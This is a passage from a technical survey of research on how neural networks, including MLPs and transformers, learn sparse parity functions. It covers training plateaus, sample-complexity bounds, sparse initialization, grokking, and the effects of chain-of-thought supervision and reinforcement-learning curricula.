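Here, the average gradient is exactly zero for every irrelevant weight. For each relevant weight, it is the product of the other k − 1 relevant weights, up to sign. If k = 3 and all weights start at 1, the relevant weights grow at a rate equal to their own square, so at time t they equal 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1.

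The network's output is correct when the relevant weights have a larger effect than the irrelevant ones combined. The table applies the formulas of Barak and colleagues to n = 300, with 100 positions in each block.

| Share of training time | Each relevant weight | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 50.0% |
| 50% | 2 | 50.2% |
| 75% | 4 | 51.5% |
| 90% | 10 | 66% |
| 95% | 20 | 94% |
| 97% | 30 | 99.6% |

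Three quarters of the way through training, the relevant weights have quadrupled, but accuracy has risen by only 1.5 percentage points. The weights grow slowly at first because each one needs the others to be large before it can grow quickly. Accuracy lags further behind because the answer is reversed whenever an odd number of blocks have the wrong sign. For k ≥ 3, the researchers prove that the share of training time spent above 49% error approaches 100% as the blocks get longer.

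That calculation uses exact gradients. For SGD with any batch size, even a single example, they prove that the error becomes small within about (n/k)^(2k−1) steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. The proof needs step sizes that adapt during training. With random starting signs, it covers only the half of starts where the product of the relevant weights is positive. The bound is also loose: in the example above, it allows ten billion steps, although only a million subsets have one position in each block.

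### What changes during the plateau

Barak and colleagues saw the same growth when they plotted every weight of a sine-wave neuron and of a ten-neuron perceptron during training. The relevant weights moved away from the rest long before the error changed, and the error began to fall only once those weights were larger than all the irrelevant ones.

A simple measure of this progress is the largest distance any weight has moved from its starting value. With small batches, each gradient is mostly sampling error, so an irrelevant weight moves almost at random, and its typical distance from the start grows as the square root of the number of steps. A relevant weight also gets a small push in a consistent direction, whose effect grows in proportion to the number of steps. This effect eventually exceeds the random movement, even if a single batch is far too small to reveal it. The measure rose steadily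 during the plateau, and it looked clearly different when the researchers trained on random labels.

They also tracked the Fourier gap during training. In a sine-wave neuron, it started somewhat smaller than in a majority vote and then grew, which their theorems do not predict.

A rising measure does not by itself prove that the Fourier gap is the cause. Barak and colleagues point out that a program checking subsets in alphabetical order also has a measure of progress, namely its place in the list. Such measures do rule out a search with no memory, in which the time already spent does not help predict the time remaining.

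*Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) found similar gradual change using a measure that does not require knowing S. The measure separates a network's last layer from the layers that feed it, and tests how well the two classes of strings remain separable after a random projection to fewer dimensions. The critical dimension is the smallest number of dimensions that usually suffices to separate them, and it falls as the network's internal representation improves.

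The experiments covered sparse parity and two other tasks, all with fixed datasets. Roughly 5% to 50% of the total fall on test strings came before test accuracy began to rise, depending on the task and the network. This supports the idea of hidden progress, though at the lower end of that range most of the improvement came during or after the jump in accuracy.

### Longer strings and other starting weights

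Training time grows as roughly nᵏ only over a limited range of n. Barak and colleagues measured training times in finer detail for n from 10 to 40 and k from 2 to 8, and in some cases for longer strings. With a constant step size, the exponent of n rose as n increased, so their results on short strings are a poor basis for predicting training time at n = 1,000.

They hypothesize that the movement of the weights is the cause. Holding the weights still until enough examples had come in would give the clearest measurement of the first gradient. Ordinary SGD changes the weights at every step, so each new batch measures a slightly different gradient. However, the growing gap in the sine-wave neuron shows that movement can also help.

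The theory also does not cover the most common starting weights, which are drawn from a uniform or normal distribution. A neuron's activation then depends on a weighted vote of the input bits, and mathematicians know little about how small that vote's correlations with parities can be. The researchers computed these correlations exactly for n = 15 by checking all 32,768 strings. A sizable fraction of the random neurons had gaps comparable to an ordinary majority vote's.

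Shoshani and Shamir later answered part of this question in the negative for large k, by proving that normally distributed weights make the correlations extremely small on average. Their theorem requires k to be large, and ReLU networks with normally distributed starting weights learned parities with k = 2, 3 and 4 in the experiments above. *Differentiable Logic Synthesis* (2026) therefore describes the result too broadly when it calls it proof that gradient descent fails on any fixed parity.

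### Fewer examples with a different update rule

The theorem for two-layer networks uses about n steps with nᵏ examples each, or n^(k+1) examples in total. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (Kou, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reduced the total to about n^(k−1), ignoring logarithmic factors, which is 10,000 times fewer examples for n = 100.

The neurons apply the kth power instead of the ReLU. The derivative then contains no parity of k + 1 bits, so the average gradient on an irrelevant weight is exactly zero. Training also uses sign SGD, which replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 or −1, or with 0 if its magnitude is below a threshold.

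1. Each step shrinks every weight by a fixed fraction, then adds the sign of the push from the gradient.
2. In about half of the neurons, the push on the relevant weights exactly makes up for the shrinking, so those weights keep their starting values.
3. The irrelevant weights get no push and fade away. In the remaining neurons, the push has the wrong direction and all the weights fade.
4. The surviving neurons contain every pattern of signs on the relevant bits in roughly equal numbers, and together they compute the parity.

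The method takes a number of steps proportional to log n, and each step uses a batch of about n^(k−1) examples. Each example gives every neuron n derivatives, so the method averages about nᵏ quantities in total, which matches the statistical query bound. But the designer has to know k to choose the right power. Kou and colleagues add that the method may work less well if the data come in a different coordinate system, because it treats each coordinate separately.

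### Finding two positions with attention

*Transformers Provably Learn Sparse XOR with Polylogarithmic Parameters* (Han and Ghoshdastidar, 2025) extends the study of the first gradient to transformers, but only for k = 2. In its version of the problem, the label is minus the product of the two relevant bits. The model has two attention heads, each of which computes a weighted average of the bits, and it outputs minus the product of the two averages.

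Each position has a fixed random vector, and each head has one adjustable vector that determines which positions it attends to. At the start, both heads attend almost equally to every position. The first gradient turns each head towards the relevant positions, and because the two heads start in opposite directions, they end up attending to different ones. With a large enough step, a single update on the exact gradient makes each head focus on one relevant bit.

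The model trains only two vectors of about (log n)⁴ numbers each, whereas the first layer of a perceptron has at least n weights. With natural logarithms, (log n)⁴ is smaller than n only for strings longer than about 5,500 bits. The design also includes much of the solution from the start, since it has exactly two heads and multiplies their outputs, so it doesn't explain why the more ordinary transformers of Barak and colleagues were harder to train.

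### Many neurons or many examples

The gap shrinks as a neuron reads more bits, so a neuron connected to only some of the bits has a larger gap. Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026) use this in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* to work out how width can replace precision.

With k = 3 and n = 100, connecting each neuron to 25 bits instead of all 100 makes the signal about four times stronger, so detecting it takes about one sixteenth as many examples. But a neuron can only reveal a relevant bit if its 25 inputs include the other two relevant bits, which happens in about one sixteenth of random choices. The network therefore needs roughly 16 times as many neurons.

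Singh and colleagues prove that this trade-off is close to the best possible in their model, where a learner receives gradients with errors of limited size. Their result depends on the effective width, the number of really different functions the neurons compute, because many identical neurons provide no more information than one. If more examples reduce the errors in the usual way, the effective width multiplied by the number of examples must be about n^(k−1).

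They tested the prediction at k = 3 on strings of 5 to 11 bits. The effective width, added up over all training steps, grew roughly as n², as predicted. The range of lengths is narrow, and their method gives only an upper estimate of the effective width.

Their model also assumes that a network can accumulate weak signals over many steps as well as it could by averaging them at fixed weights. Singh and colleagues suspect that SGD with a constant step size accumulates them less efficiently, which would fit the rising exponents on longer strings. They leave open whether SGD on single examples is bound by the statistical query limit or can use information in individual examples to do better.

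## What networks pay in data, width, time and luck

In online training, a network gets a fresh batch at every step and never runs out of examples, so experiments mostly measure computation. In offline training, the network reuses one fixed set of m examples many times. Sparse parity then tests sample complexity, because a network with too few examples will memorise their labels without finding S.

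*Pareto Frontiers in Deep Feature Learning*, by Edelman, Goel and colleagues, is the conference version of the paper that compares the task to a light bulb. It reports that the number of examples a network needs is not fixed, because a wider network, a longer run or a lucky start can make up for missing data.

### One bound for four resources

Edelman and colleagues restate the statistical query bound in terms of four quantities: the number of parameters P, the number of gradient steps T, the number of examples m, and the probability that training succeeds. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the bound for the hardest subset of size k is

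chance of success ≤ 2·P·T·m / N

where N is the number of subsets. As before, each parameter counts as one query per step, and the errors in the answers may be as unhelpful as possible. More examples make the answers more precise.

For n = 100 and k = 10, a network with 1,000 neurons has about 100,000 weights. If it takes 1,000 steps on 10,000 examples, its chance of success is at most 12%. Doubling the width, the dataset or the number of steps doubles this limit, and a second attempt from new starting weights nearly doubles it.

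Enumeration is an extreme case of the trade-off between data and computation. It needs only about log N examples, but it makes N queries. A learner can make those queries one after another, which takes time, or all at once, which takes width. It can also test only a random tenth of the subsets, with a 10% chance of success.

The formula describes how the resources combine, but it is a poor guide to how much of each a network actually needs. For n = 100 and k = 3, it allows a 10-neuron network with 100 examples to succeed with certainty after a single step, which no real network comes close to doing.

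If a network is so wide, or trained so gently, that its weights barely move, it behaves like a fixed set of features with adjustable output weights. It then needs on the order of nᵏ examples, however wide it is and however long it trains.

### Why a few neurons need less data

A neuron that reads fewer bits has a larger Fourier gap, provided that those bits include the relevant ones. Edelman and colleagues therefore initialize each neuron sparsely, setting s randomly chosen weights to 1 and the rest to 0. All the weights can change during training.

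For n = 101 and k = 4, the earlier calculation shows that a neuron that reads all 101 bits needs about 210 million examples to separate the relevant bits from the others in its first gradient. A neuron that starts with 21 bits, including all four relevant ones, needs about 2.2 million, but only one neuron in 680 starts with such a set. If a neuron's 21 bits miss two or more of the relevant ones, its average gradient contains no information about S.

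A network of 100 such neurons has a 14% chance of containing at least one lucky neuron, while a network of 10,000 has about 15. All the neurons train at the same time, so extra width acts as a parallel search. Researchers call the lucky neurons "winning lottery tickets".

For even k, the researchers prove that a network with about (n/s)ᵏ neurons learns the parity from about (s/k)^(k−1)·n² examples, leaving out constants and logarithms. If s is a fixed fraction of n, the width does not depend on n, but the number of examples grows as n^(k+1). If s is constant, the number of examples grows only as n², but the width grows as nᵏ. They add that ignoring very small gradient entries would remove the n² factor.

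A neuron can also start with large weights on fewer bits than S contains. Suppose n = 100 and k = 4, and each neuron starts with a weight of 1 on two bits and a tiny weight on all the others. In half of all strings the two bits differ and cancel, so the tiny weights determine whether the neuron is active. If both bits are relevant, their product in those strings is always −1, and the label depends only on the other two relevant bits. The problem is then reduced to one with k = 2, which takes tens of thousands of examples instead of hundreds of millions. About one neuron in 825 starts with two relevant bits. The proof for this case covers only a single training step, after which some part of the network approximately computes the parity.

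### What 200,000 training runs showed

To test these predictions with ordinary training, Edelman and colleagues ran about 200,000 experiments on two-layer ReLU networks. They used strings of 50 to 300 bits with k = 3 or 4, datasets of 100 to a million examples, and widths from 10 to 100,000 neurons. They ran each combination 50 times and counted a run as a success if it reached 90% test accuracy within 100,000 steps.

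The table gives the percentage of successful runs for k = 3. The ordinary start draws every weight from a uniform distribution, and the sparse start gives each neuron two non-zero weights.

| Neurons | n = 100, 3,000 examples, ordinary | n = 100, 3,000 examples, sparse | n = 200, 6,000 examples, ordinary | n = 200, 6,000 examples, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
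| 1,000 | 26 | 42 | 0 | 2 |
| 3,000 | 50 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 56 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 96 | 100 | 2 | 100 |

Extra width never clearly hurt performance, although a network with 100,000 neurons can memorise 3,000 labels far more easily than one with 10. The sparse start mattered most on the hardest problems. For n = 300 and k = 4, which has 331 million possible subsets, no run with the ordinary start succeeded on a stored dataset, even one with a million examples. With the sparse start, every run at the largest width succeeded with 10,000 examples.

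These are still large amounts of data. By the counting argument, about 27 examples are enough for n = 100 and k = 3. The researchers also chose two non-zero weights by trial and error, and say they do not fully understand why two works best.

A separate experiment tested the lottery-ticket explanation. The researchers trained a network of 100 neurons with sparse starting weights on fresh examples, with n = 50 and k = 5, and kept the five neurons with the largest final weights. They reset those five to their starting weights and trained them alone, with the examples in a different random order. The five learned quickly, whereas most random networks of five neurons did not. Their advantage was therefore already in their starting weights.

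More data sometimes lowered the success rate. For n = 200 and k = 3, every run with 10,000 neurons and standard initialization succeeded on 20,000 examples, but only 2% succeeded on 100,000. With fresh examples at every step, all runs succeeded again. The researchers don't explain this drop, but they found that the dataset sizes at which it happens depend on weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step.

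### Random forests and real tables

If sparse parity resembles real tabular data, width and sparse starting weights should also help networks learn from real tables. Edelman and colleagues tried both on 16 standard classification datasets from areas such as finance, health care and physics, with 8 to 420 columns. They compared the networks with random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees and usually do well on tabular data. Decision trees split the data on one column at a time, so they can easily ignore irrelevant columns.

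Wider networks were more accurate in almost all cases. Starting with sparse weights helped on some datasets, especially when the networks trained on only a small part of the data. As with parity, two non-zero weights per neuron worked better than four.

With all the training data, the best network had a lower error than the best forest on seven of the 16 datasets. That number fell to five with a tenth of the data and two with a hundredth. The changes that helped with parity also helped on real tabular data, but they did not make networks better than forests when data were scarce, which is where the parity results would matter most. The networks performed best with two or three hidden layers, while the parity experiments used one. The researchers call these tests preliminary.

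### Fewer examples without a huge network

A sparse initialization reduces the number of examples a network needs, but it requires more neurons. By contrast, the sign SGD method of Kou and colleagues needs about n^(k−1) examples but only 2^(order k) neurons, a width that does not depend on n.

The width comes from the number of sign patterns on the relevant bits. For k = 3 there are eight, and one neuron for each is enough. Each neuron multiplies the three bits by its own signs, adds them up and cubes the sum. For any string, the sum is 3 for one neuron, 1 for three, −1 for three and −3 for one. The output layer multiplies each cube by the product of that neuron's signs and adds the results, which gives 27 − 3 − 3 + 27 = 48 times the correct label. Training starts from random signs, so the network needs more neurons than this, at least a constant times 5ᵏ, for every pattern to appear about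 equally often.

This does not violate the statistical query bound of about nᵏ, because each example supplies n derivatives per neuron. For n = 100 and k = 3, about 10,000 examples supply about a million derivatives per neuron, which is n³.

The table applies the same count to other methods. It leaves out logarithms and factors that depend only on k.

| Method | Neurons | Examples | Neurons × n × examples |
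|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with a dense start (Barak and colleagues) | constant | n^(k+1) | n^(k+2) |
| Sparse start, s constant (Edelman and colleagues) | nᵏ | n² | n^(k+3) |
| Sign SGD (Kou and colleagues) | constant | n^(k−1) | nᵏ |

By this measure, the sparse start uses fewer examples but more total computation, while sign SGD reduces both. Kou and colleagues also cite mean-field Langevin dynamics, a method by Suzuki and others that needs only about n examples, but the network width and number of steps both grow exponentially with n.

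The sign SGD theorem assumes fresh examples at every step, so it doesn't show that a network could reach the same accuracy by reusing a smaller dataset.

### Memorising first and generalising later

When a dataset is barely large enough, a network often fits all its training examples long before it does better than chance on new ones. Researchers call this delayed success grokking. In the experiments of Edelman and colleagues, training took many more steps when the dataset was close to the smallest that worked, so a network can make up for having fewer examples by training longer.

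Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, looked inside a network while this happened. They trained a network of 1,000 ReLU neurons on 1,000 examples with n = 40 and k = 3. About 23 examples would have been enough to identify S, so the training data already determined S while the network was memorising.

To find which neurons the predictions depended on, they removed neurons one at a time, starting with the smallest incoming weights, for as long as the predictions stayed the same. The predictions depended on a large part of the network until test accuracy rose, and then on six neurons in three of the runs and eight in the other two. These neurons had been nearly inactive during memorisation. Their weights then grew rapidly, while weight decay shrank the other neurons' weights.

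Merrill and colleagues describe this as a competition between a dense subnetwork that memorises and a sparse one that computes the parity. They suggest that the sparse subnetwork checks for particular patterns of the three relevant bits, because simple designs of that kind use exactly six or eight neurons. The matching neuron count is only weak evidence for this. A four-neuron solution also exists, but none of the five runs found it.

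*Two Speeds of Learning* attributes the delay to the last layer, which fits the training labels while the earlier layers are still improving, using features that are not yet good enough for new strings. The researchers measured how well the last layer's gradients matched the labels on training strings and on test strings. The difference between the two was usually largest after the network had fitted its training set and before test accuracy rose, and it faded as the network began to generalise. It was much smaller in networks trained under conditions that did not produce grokking.

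Changing the update rule can shorten the delay. For a layer of neurons, the gradient is a table with one row per neuron and one column per input. It can be split into independent patterns of change, some far larger than others, and ordinary gradient descent moves mainly along the large ones. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) rescales the patterns to the same size. With this change, test accuracy rose after a few passes through the data on the same parities where ordinary SGD went through the long plateaus described earlier.

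This saves steps, although each step takes more computation because the computer has to find the patterns first. The researchers suggest switching back to ordinary SGD once the network generalises. Their proof covers a linear model with two inputs, and they offer no theorem for parities. Like sign SGD, the method discards the size of the gradient and keeps its direction, but it does so for each pattern rather than each weight.

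### MLPs and transformers on small datasets

Paren compared an MLP with a small GPT-type transformer on parities where half of the bits are relevant. Paren trained both with versions of Adam on batches of 256 examples. With 10,000 steps, the MLP reliably learned parities on strings of up to 16 bits from 8,000 examples and up to 22 bits from 80,000.

The transformer did not benefit from extra data in the same way. The table gives the longest strings on which it averaged at least 99% test accuracy, first with 10,000 training steps and then with a number of steps proportional to the dataset's size.

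| Training examples | Longest n, 10,000 steps | Longest n, proportional steps | Proportional steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 14 | 14 | 3,000 |
| 8,000 | 16 | 16 | 10,000 |
| 24,000 | 16 | 16 | 30,000 |
| 80,000 | 10 | 18 | 100,000 |
| 240,000 | not tested | 20 | 300,000 |
| Fresh at every step | 8 | not tested | not tested |

With n = 18 and 10,000 steps, the transformer failed in two ways. On 2,400 examples it reached 99% training accuracy but 54% test accuracy, so it had memorised them. On 80,000 examples its training accuracy was only 51%, so it had hardly begun to learn. Training for more steps partly fixed the second problem, which suggests that large datasets slow the transformer's learning without lowering the accuracy it can eventually reach.

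Paren also reports that at n = 22 the transformer fitted 24,000 examples better than 240,000, even though it trained for ten times as many steps on the larger dataset. This is weaker evidence of slower learning, because fewer examples are easier to memorise. Test accuracy was higher with the larger dataset, at 70% against 60%. These figures are averages over a few runs, and two complete successes in five, with the other three at chance, would also give 70%.

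The transformer did worst on fresh examples, where it stayed at 50% for n = 12. Paren says the model never sees an example twice in these runs, but there are only 4,096 strings of 12 bits and a run draws 2.56 million examples, so each string appears about 625 times. The transformer reached 97.5% with a dataset of 80,000 examples, which also contains practically every 12-bit string.

A lack of repeated strings cannot explain the failure at this length. A more likely explanation is that a stored dataset helps training because it is slightly uneven. Some strings appear more often than others by chance, which creates small correlations that are absent from the full distribution. These correlations push the weights in the same direction on every pass, whereas with fresh examples they change at each step and cancel out. Paren cites a 2026 study by Liu and colleagues that attributes faster training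 on small datasets to such sampling biases, but did not measure the gradients to check this here.

With 80,000 examples and 10,000 steps, the transformer did best on a mixed schedule that made use of the effect. It trained on 8,000 of the examples for the first 9,000 steps and on all 80,000 for the last 1,000.

Wrong labels reversed the ranking of the two networks. When Paren varied the noise rate from 0 to 0.4, the MLP often memorised the wrong labels, while the transformer more often found the parity. Longer strings hurt the transformer more than the MLP.

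The result on noise agrees with earlier work by Satwik Bhattamishra and colleagues. In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022), transformers learned a parity with n = 40 and k = 4 almost perfectly, even when some labels were wrong. LSTMs, which read the string one bit at a time, memorised the training set and did poorly on new strings.

That success came at n = 40 and k = 4, where there are 91,390 possible subsets, while Paren's transformer failed at n = 12 and k = 6, where there are only 924. The training data may explain part of the difference, since Bhattamishra and colleagues used stored datasets, on which Paren's transformer also learned 12-bit strings. Difficulty also depends on how strongly the gradient favors the relevant bits. In the majority-vote calculation, the gradient on a relevant bit is about 12 times as large as on an irrelevant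 one for n = 41 and k = 4, but only 1.4 times as large for n = 13 and k = 6. That calculation describes a neuron in an MLP, so it is only a rough guide to transformers.

The comparison does not show that either design is better in general, because Paren's transformer had about 35 times as many parameters as the MLP, a lower learning rate and more measures against memorising. The extra parameters do not explain its trouble with fresh examples, though. An MLP with about 2,000 parameters learned 18-bit strings from fresh examples, while a transformer with about 40,000 had trouble at eight bits.

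Paren also tested what happens when easier clues are available. Each input combined five short parities, each matching the label 60% of the time, with one longer parity that always matched it. A majority vote of the five short parities is right 68% of the time, so a network can beat chance without finding the longer one. With 8,000 examples, both networks fitted the training set but usually missed the longer parity when it involved strings of ten or more bits. Training on fresh examples for 100,000 steps improved the MLP's accuracy but often lowered the transformer's.

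## Versions of the task that become easy

The proofs that gradient-based learners are slow assume that inputs are uniformly random and that each string comes with only its final label. When either assumption fails, networks can learn parities with dozens of relevant bits. But several of the ways to change these conditions require someone who already knows S to prepare the data.

| Change | Assumption it removes | What someone must know to supply it |
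|---|---|---|
| Labels for partial parities | The learner sees only the final label | S |
| A few worked solutions, then reinforcement learning | No example shows more than the final label | S, unless all bits count |
| Rewards for partial parities, easiest first | A partly right answer earns nothing | S |
| Strings with few 1s | Inputs are uniformly random, so different parities are uncorrelated | Nothing about S |

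### Labels for partial parities

Suppose n = 100 and S = {3, 20, 41, 77}. Of the 3,921,225 subsets of four positions, only S has a parity that is correlated with the label y. Now suppose each example also includes two partial parities, a = x₃·x₂₀ and b = x₄₁·x₇₇.

1. To predict a, the learner tests the 4,950 pairs of positions. The pair {3, 20} has correlation 1 with a, and every other pair has correlation 0.
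2. It finds {41, 77} from b in the same way.
3. To predict y, it treats a and b as two extra inputs. Of the 5,151 pairs it can now form, only {a, b} is correlated with y.

The learner tests about 15,000 pairs instead of nearly four million subsets. The gradient signal is also much stronger. Revealing two relevant bits takes about 10,000 times fewer examples than revealing four, according to the earlier majority-vote calculation for strings of about this length.

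Researchers call such extra labels intermediate supervision. When a language model writes out the steps before its answer, they call the steps a chain of thought.

A chain that adds one relevant bit at a time makes the search easier still. Here the chain would be x₃, then x₃·x₂₀, then x₃·x₂₀·x₄₁, then y. Each entry after the first is the previous entry multiplied by a new bit, so it equals the new bit when the previous entry is +1 and the opposite of that bit when the previous entry is −1. A learner that treats these two cases separately has only 100 single positions to test at each step, or 400 in total.

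### Proofs and experiments with partial parities

In *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) proved that a simple recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time, can learn parities where half of the bits are relevant if it is also trained on the partial parities. The training labels form a tree, with parities of pairs of bits at the bottom, then parities of pairs of those parities, and so on up to the final label. During training, the network receives the correct earlier labels when it predicts the next one (teacher forcing). At test time it uses its own predictions.

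The proof relies on two facts. First, each step combines only two earlier values, which matters because the number of examples in the theorem grows exponentially with the number of values a step combines. Second, errors build up slowly. With 16 relevant bits there are 15 steps, so if each step is wrong on 0.1% of strings, the final answer is wrong on at most 1.5%.

Training therefore takes a number of steps polynomial in n, whereas gradient descent on exact averages needs exponentially many without the extra labels. The same reasoning applies to any function computable in polynomial time, because a circuit of simple gates can compute it and each gate's output can serve as a label.

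Wies and colleagues also trained a transformer the size of BERT-base, an early language model, on strings of 8 to 256 bits. With 16 relevant bits out of 32, there are 601 million possible sets of relevant bits. The transformer learned this case easily with the partial parities, but without them it had not begun to learn after more than two million training steps.

They leave open whether a fixed number of partial parities would help as much. One extra label, giving the parity of half the bits in S, would cut the 32-bit search from 601 million subsets to about 21 million. But if the number of extra labels stays fixed while k grows in proportion to n, at least one piece of S also grows in proportion to n, so enumerating subsets would still take exponential time.

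**A single gradient step.** *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2025) extended the result to a one-layer transformer. Its attention layer averages the values at the positions it attends to. A fixed function then turns the average of two signs into their product by mapping 0 to −1 and both +1 and −1 to +1. Training only has to direct attention to the right two positions at each step.

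1. At the start, the attention is spread evenly over all positions.
2. The gradient contains averages of a step's correct label multiplied by two earlier values. If these are the two values that the step combines, the product is +1 in every example. For other pairs, the average is close to zero.
3. With somewhat more than n² examples, the difference is clear. One large step then moves nearly all the attention to the right positions, for every partial parity at once.

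This works because teacher forcing supplies the correct inputs to every step from the start of training, so the model can learn each step without first learning the earlier ones.

Kim and Suzuki also proved a lower bound for learners that see only the final label, when k grows in proportion to n and the gradients contain small worst-case errors. With at least n^(11+ε) examples, for any constant ε > 0, such a learner needs more than about n^(ε/4) steps. For n = 64 and ε = 1, that is about three steps, and the theorem applies only with more examples than there are 64-bit strings. If the number of examples is exponential in n, no polynomial number of steps is enough.

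Their experiments are more informative about strings of practical length. They trained one-layer transformers on 100,000 strings of 64 bits, with 8, 16 or 32 relevant bits. For k = 32:

- The model trained on final labels alone stopped improving almost immediately.
- The model with teacher forcing solved the problem.
- A model trained on all the partial parities, but building on its own earlier predictions, reduced its error on the partial parities and never learned to predict the final label.

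The third model failed because mistakes low in the tree made the later steps meaningless. Kim and Suzuki fixed this with a filter that blanks out a level's output until the level below gives informative answers. The network then learned the levels one after another. The filter uses only unlabelled random strings, but the network still trains on every partial parity.

*From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a one-layer transformer can learn from about n examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, when they include a chain of thought that adds one bit at a time. Without the chain, the transformer needs a number of examples exponential in k if it has fewer than about n·k / log n parameters and makes a fixed number of passes over the data.

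Like the results of Kol and colleagues, that lower bound relies on limited memory, so it does not cover the large networks that people normally use. The positive theorem also assumes that k, the number of relevant bits, lies between n divided by the fifth power of a logarithm and n divided by the fourth power of the same logarithm. With natural logarithms and a 10% chance of failure, k would have to be less than 1 unless the strings are more than 23,000 bits long.

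The experiments used ordinary transformers with one to four layers and fresh examples at every training step. For n = 30 and k from 1 to 4, the number of examples needed grew exponentially with k without the chain, and far more slowly with it. For n = 100, a one-layer transformer without the chain failed to learn the task within the limit of 10 million examples once k reached 4, but with the chain it succeeded at every k tested from 20 to 100. In a trained model with n = 40 and k = 20, each step of the chain attended mainly to one relevant position, so the attention pattern revealed S.

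Wen and colleagues found that repeating a small dataset makes the task easier without requiring extra labels. For n = 20 and k = 6, almost all their transformers learned the parity from 10,000 examples within 1,000 passes. With the chain, training took five passes. A four-layer transformer without the chain learned from 50,000 examples but failed on a million. Paren's transformer also did worse with larger datasets.

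### How reinforcement learning makes rare solutions common

In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) studied training on data where only a few examples include the steps. Their task is to compute the parity of all the input bits, so there is no hidden subset. A fraction p of the training sequences are long and list the running parities x₁, x₁·x₂ and so on up to the answer. The rest are short and give only the answer.

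A transformer first learns to predict the next token of these sequences. Then, in reinforcement learning, it generates answers, a program checks them, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely.

In the first stage, the model learns to write long solutions but not to compute the parity of 50 bits in one step. (Abbe and colleagues showed that some starting weights make full parity learnable.) If the model samples its output at random, it writes a correct long solution with probability p and otherwise guesses, so its answer is right with probability (1 + p)/2.

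In tests, however, a model often picks the most likely token each time, which is called greedy decoding. When p is below 1/3, greedy decoding never produces the long solution:

1. Every long solution starts with x₁, and a short answer equals x₁ half the time. The first token is therefore x₁ with probability (1 + p)/2, which is more than half, so the model writes x₁.
2. After x₁, the sequence continues with probability 2p/(1 + p) and stops with probability (1 − p)/(1 + p).
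3. If p is below 1/3, stopping is more likely. The model answers x₁, which is right half the time.

With p = 0.25, for example, the probabilities of continuing and stopping are 40% and 60%.

Reinforcement learning raises the share of long solutions because they are almost always correct, while short guesses are correct half the time. The odds of a long solution are therefore twice as high among the rewarded answers as among all answers. After training on the rewarded answers, the model writes long solutions at this higher rate, and the next round doubles the odds again. If the share starts at p = 0.25, one round raises it to 40%. If it starts at 1%, it rises to 2%, 4%, 7%, 14%, 24% and 39%, passing one third in the sixth round.

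In the experiments with 50 bits and p = 0.25, greedy accuracy was still about 50% after next-token training on roughly 10 million sequences. Reinforcement learning on a tiny fraction as many sequences then raised it to 100%, and the typical answer grew from one token to 50. When reinforcement learning started too early, it sometimes failed, even though the answers became longer.

Tsilivis and colleagues proved a version of this result for a simpler model built from linear predictors and trained with a reward that checks every step. Training takes a polynomial number of steps as long as p is not exponentially small in the number of bits.

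The method amplifies solutions that the model can already write, but it does not discover the steps. In a test on seven-digit multiplication with worked solutions in 10% of the data, the model failed to learn those solutions in the first stage, and reinforcement learning then failed too. Anyone can write worked solutions for full parity by listing the running parities, but only someone who knows S could write them for a hidden subset.

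*Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025) extends the theory to sparse parities. It analyses transformers that build the answer in layers, where each token is the product of two tokens from the previous layer, and proves that reinforcement learning can train the attention to select the right pairs.

### Curricula that reward one step at a time

A curriculum presents easier versions of a task before harder ones. *Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a transformer that can already combine two bits correctly and write a chain of running parities. At first the transformer chooses each position at random, and reinforcement learning has to teach it which ones to choose.

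If the reward depends only on the final answer, a chain with wrong positions still earns the reward half the time. Choosing the right first position makes a difference only if the model also gets every later choice right, which happens with probability about 1/nᵏ. Detecting a difference that small takes about n²ᵏ attempts.

The researchers analyse two curricula that avoid this problem:

- The first cuts the chain short after one step and rewards the model for matching the first relevant bit. It then allows two steps and rewards the parity of the first two relevant bits, and so on.
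- The second supplies the correct opening steps and asks the model to finish the chain. It gives fewer of these hints at each stage.

In both cases, the right choice changes the chance of a reward by about 1/n at every stage, so each stage needs about n² samples. The total is about (k + 1)·n² samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, compared with at least n^(2k+2) for a single update on the final reward alone. For n = 8 and k = 3, these formulas give 256 and 16.8 million samples.

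In an experiment of that size, both curricula succeeded after 76 samples, while training without a curriculum took 1,600,076. A related method leaves the model unchanged and searches for the right chain when the model answers. It needed 1,410 reward checks with a curriculum and 251,410 without one. The differences are exactly 1,600,000 and 250,000, which suggests that the researchers measured the slower runs only at wide intervals.

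The comparison also makes the original problem look harder than it is. There are only 56 subsets of three positions out of eight, and about 16 labelled examples are enough to identify S. Most of the 1.6 million samples are needed because training relies on a reward that wrong chains also receive half the time. Bu and colleagues note that their lower bound applies to plain gradient updates and that methods such as Gaussian elimination can do better.

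### Does the help give the answer away?

When the subset S is hidden, the worked chains reveal it. Multiplying each entry in a chain by the previous one recovers a single relevant bit. With n = 100, about 20 examples would let a simple program match all of these bits to their positions, however many there are. The first stage of the reward curriculum reveals the first relevant bit in the same way. Success on these versions is therefore not evidence that a network can find a hidden rule from the final labels alone.

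But a gradient-based learner can't always use information that a simple program could. The standard task, for example, is easy for a program that solves equations but hard for such a learner. Kim and Suzuki's third model trained on every partial parity and still failed. Their results, and those of Wies and colleagues, show that the same architecture computes the answer once training includes the steps, so the failures on the standard task are not due to the network being too small.

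Bu and colleagues cite work by Panigrahi and others in which a student network learns parity with the help of checkpoints from a teacher network. No person has to know S in advance, but the teacher first has to do the full search for S.

### Strings with few 1s

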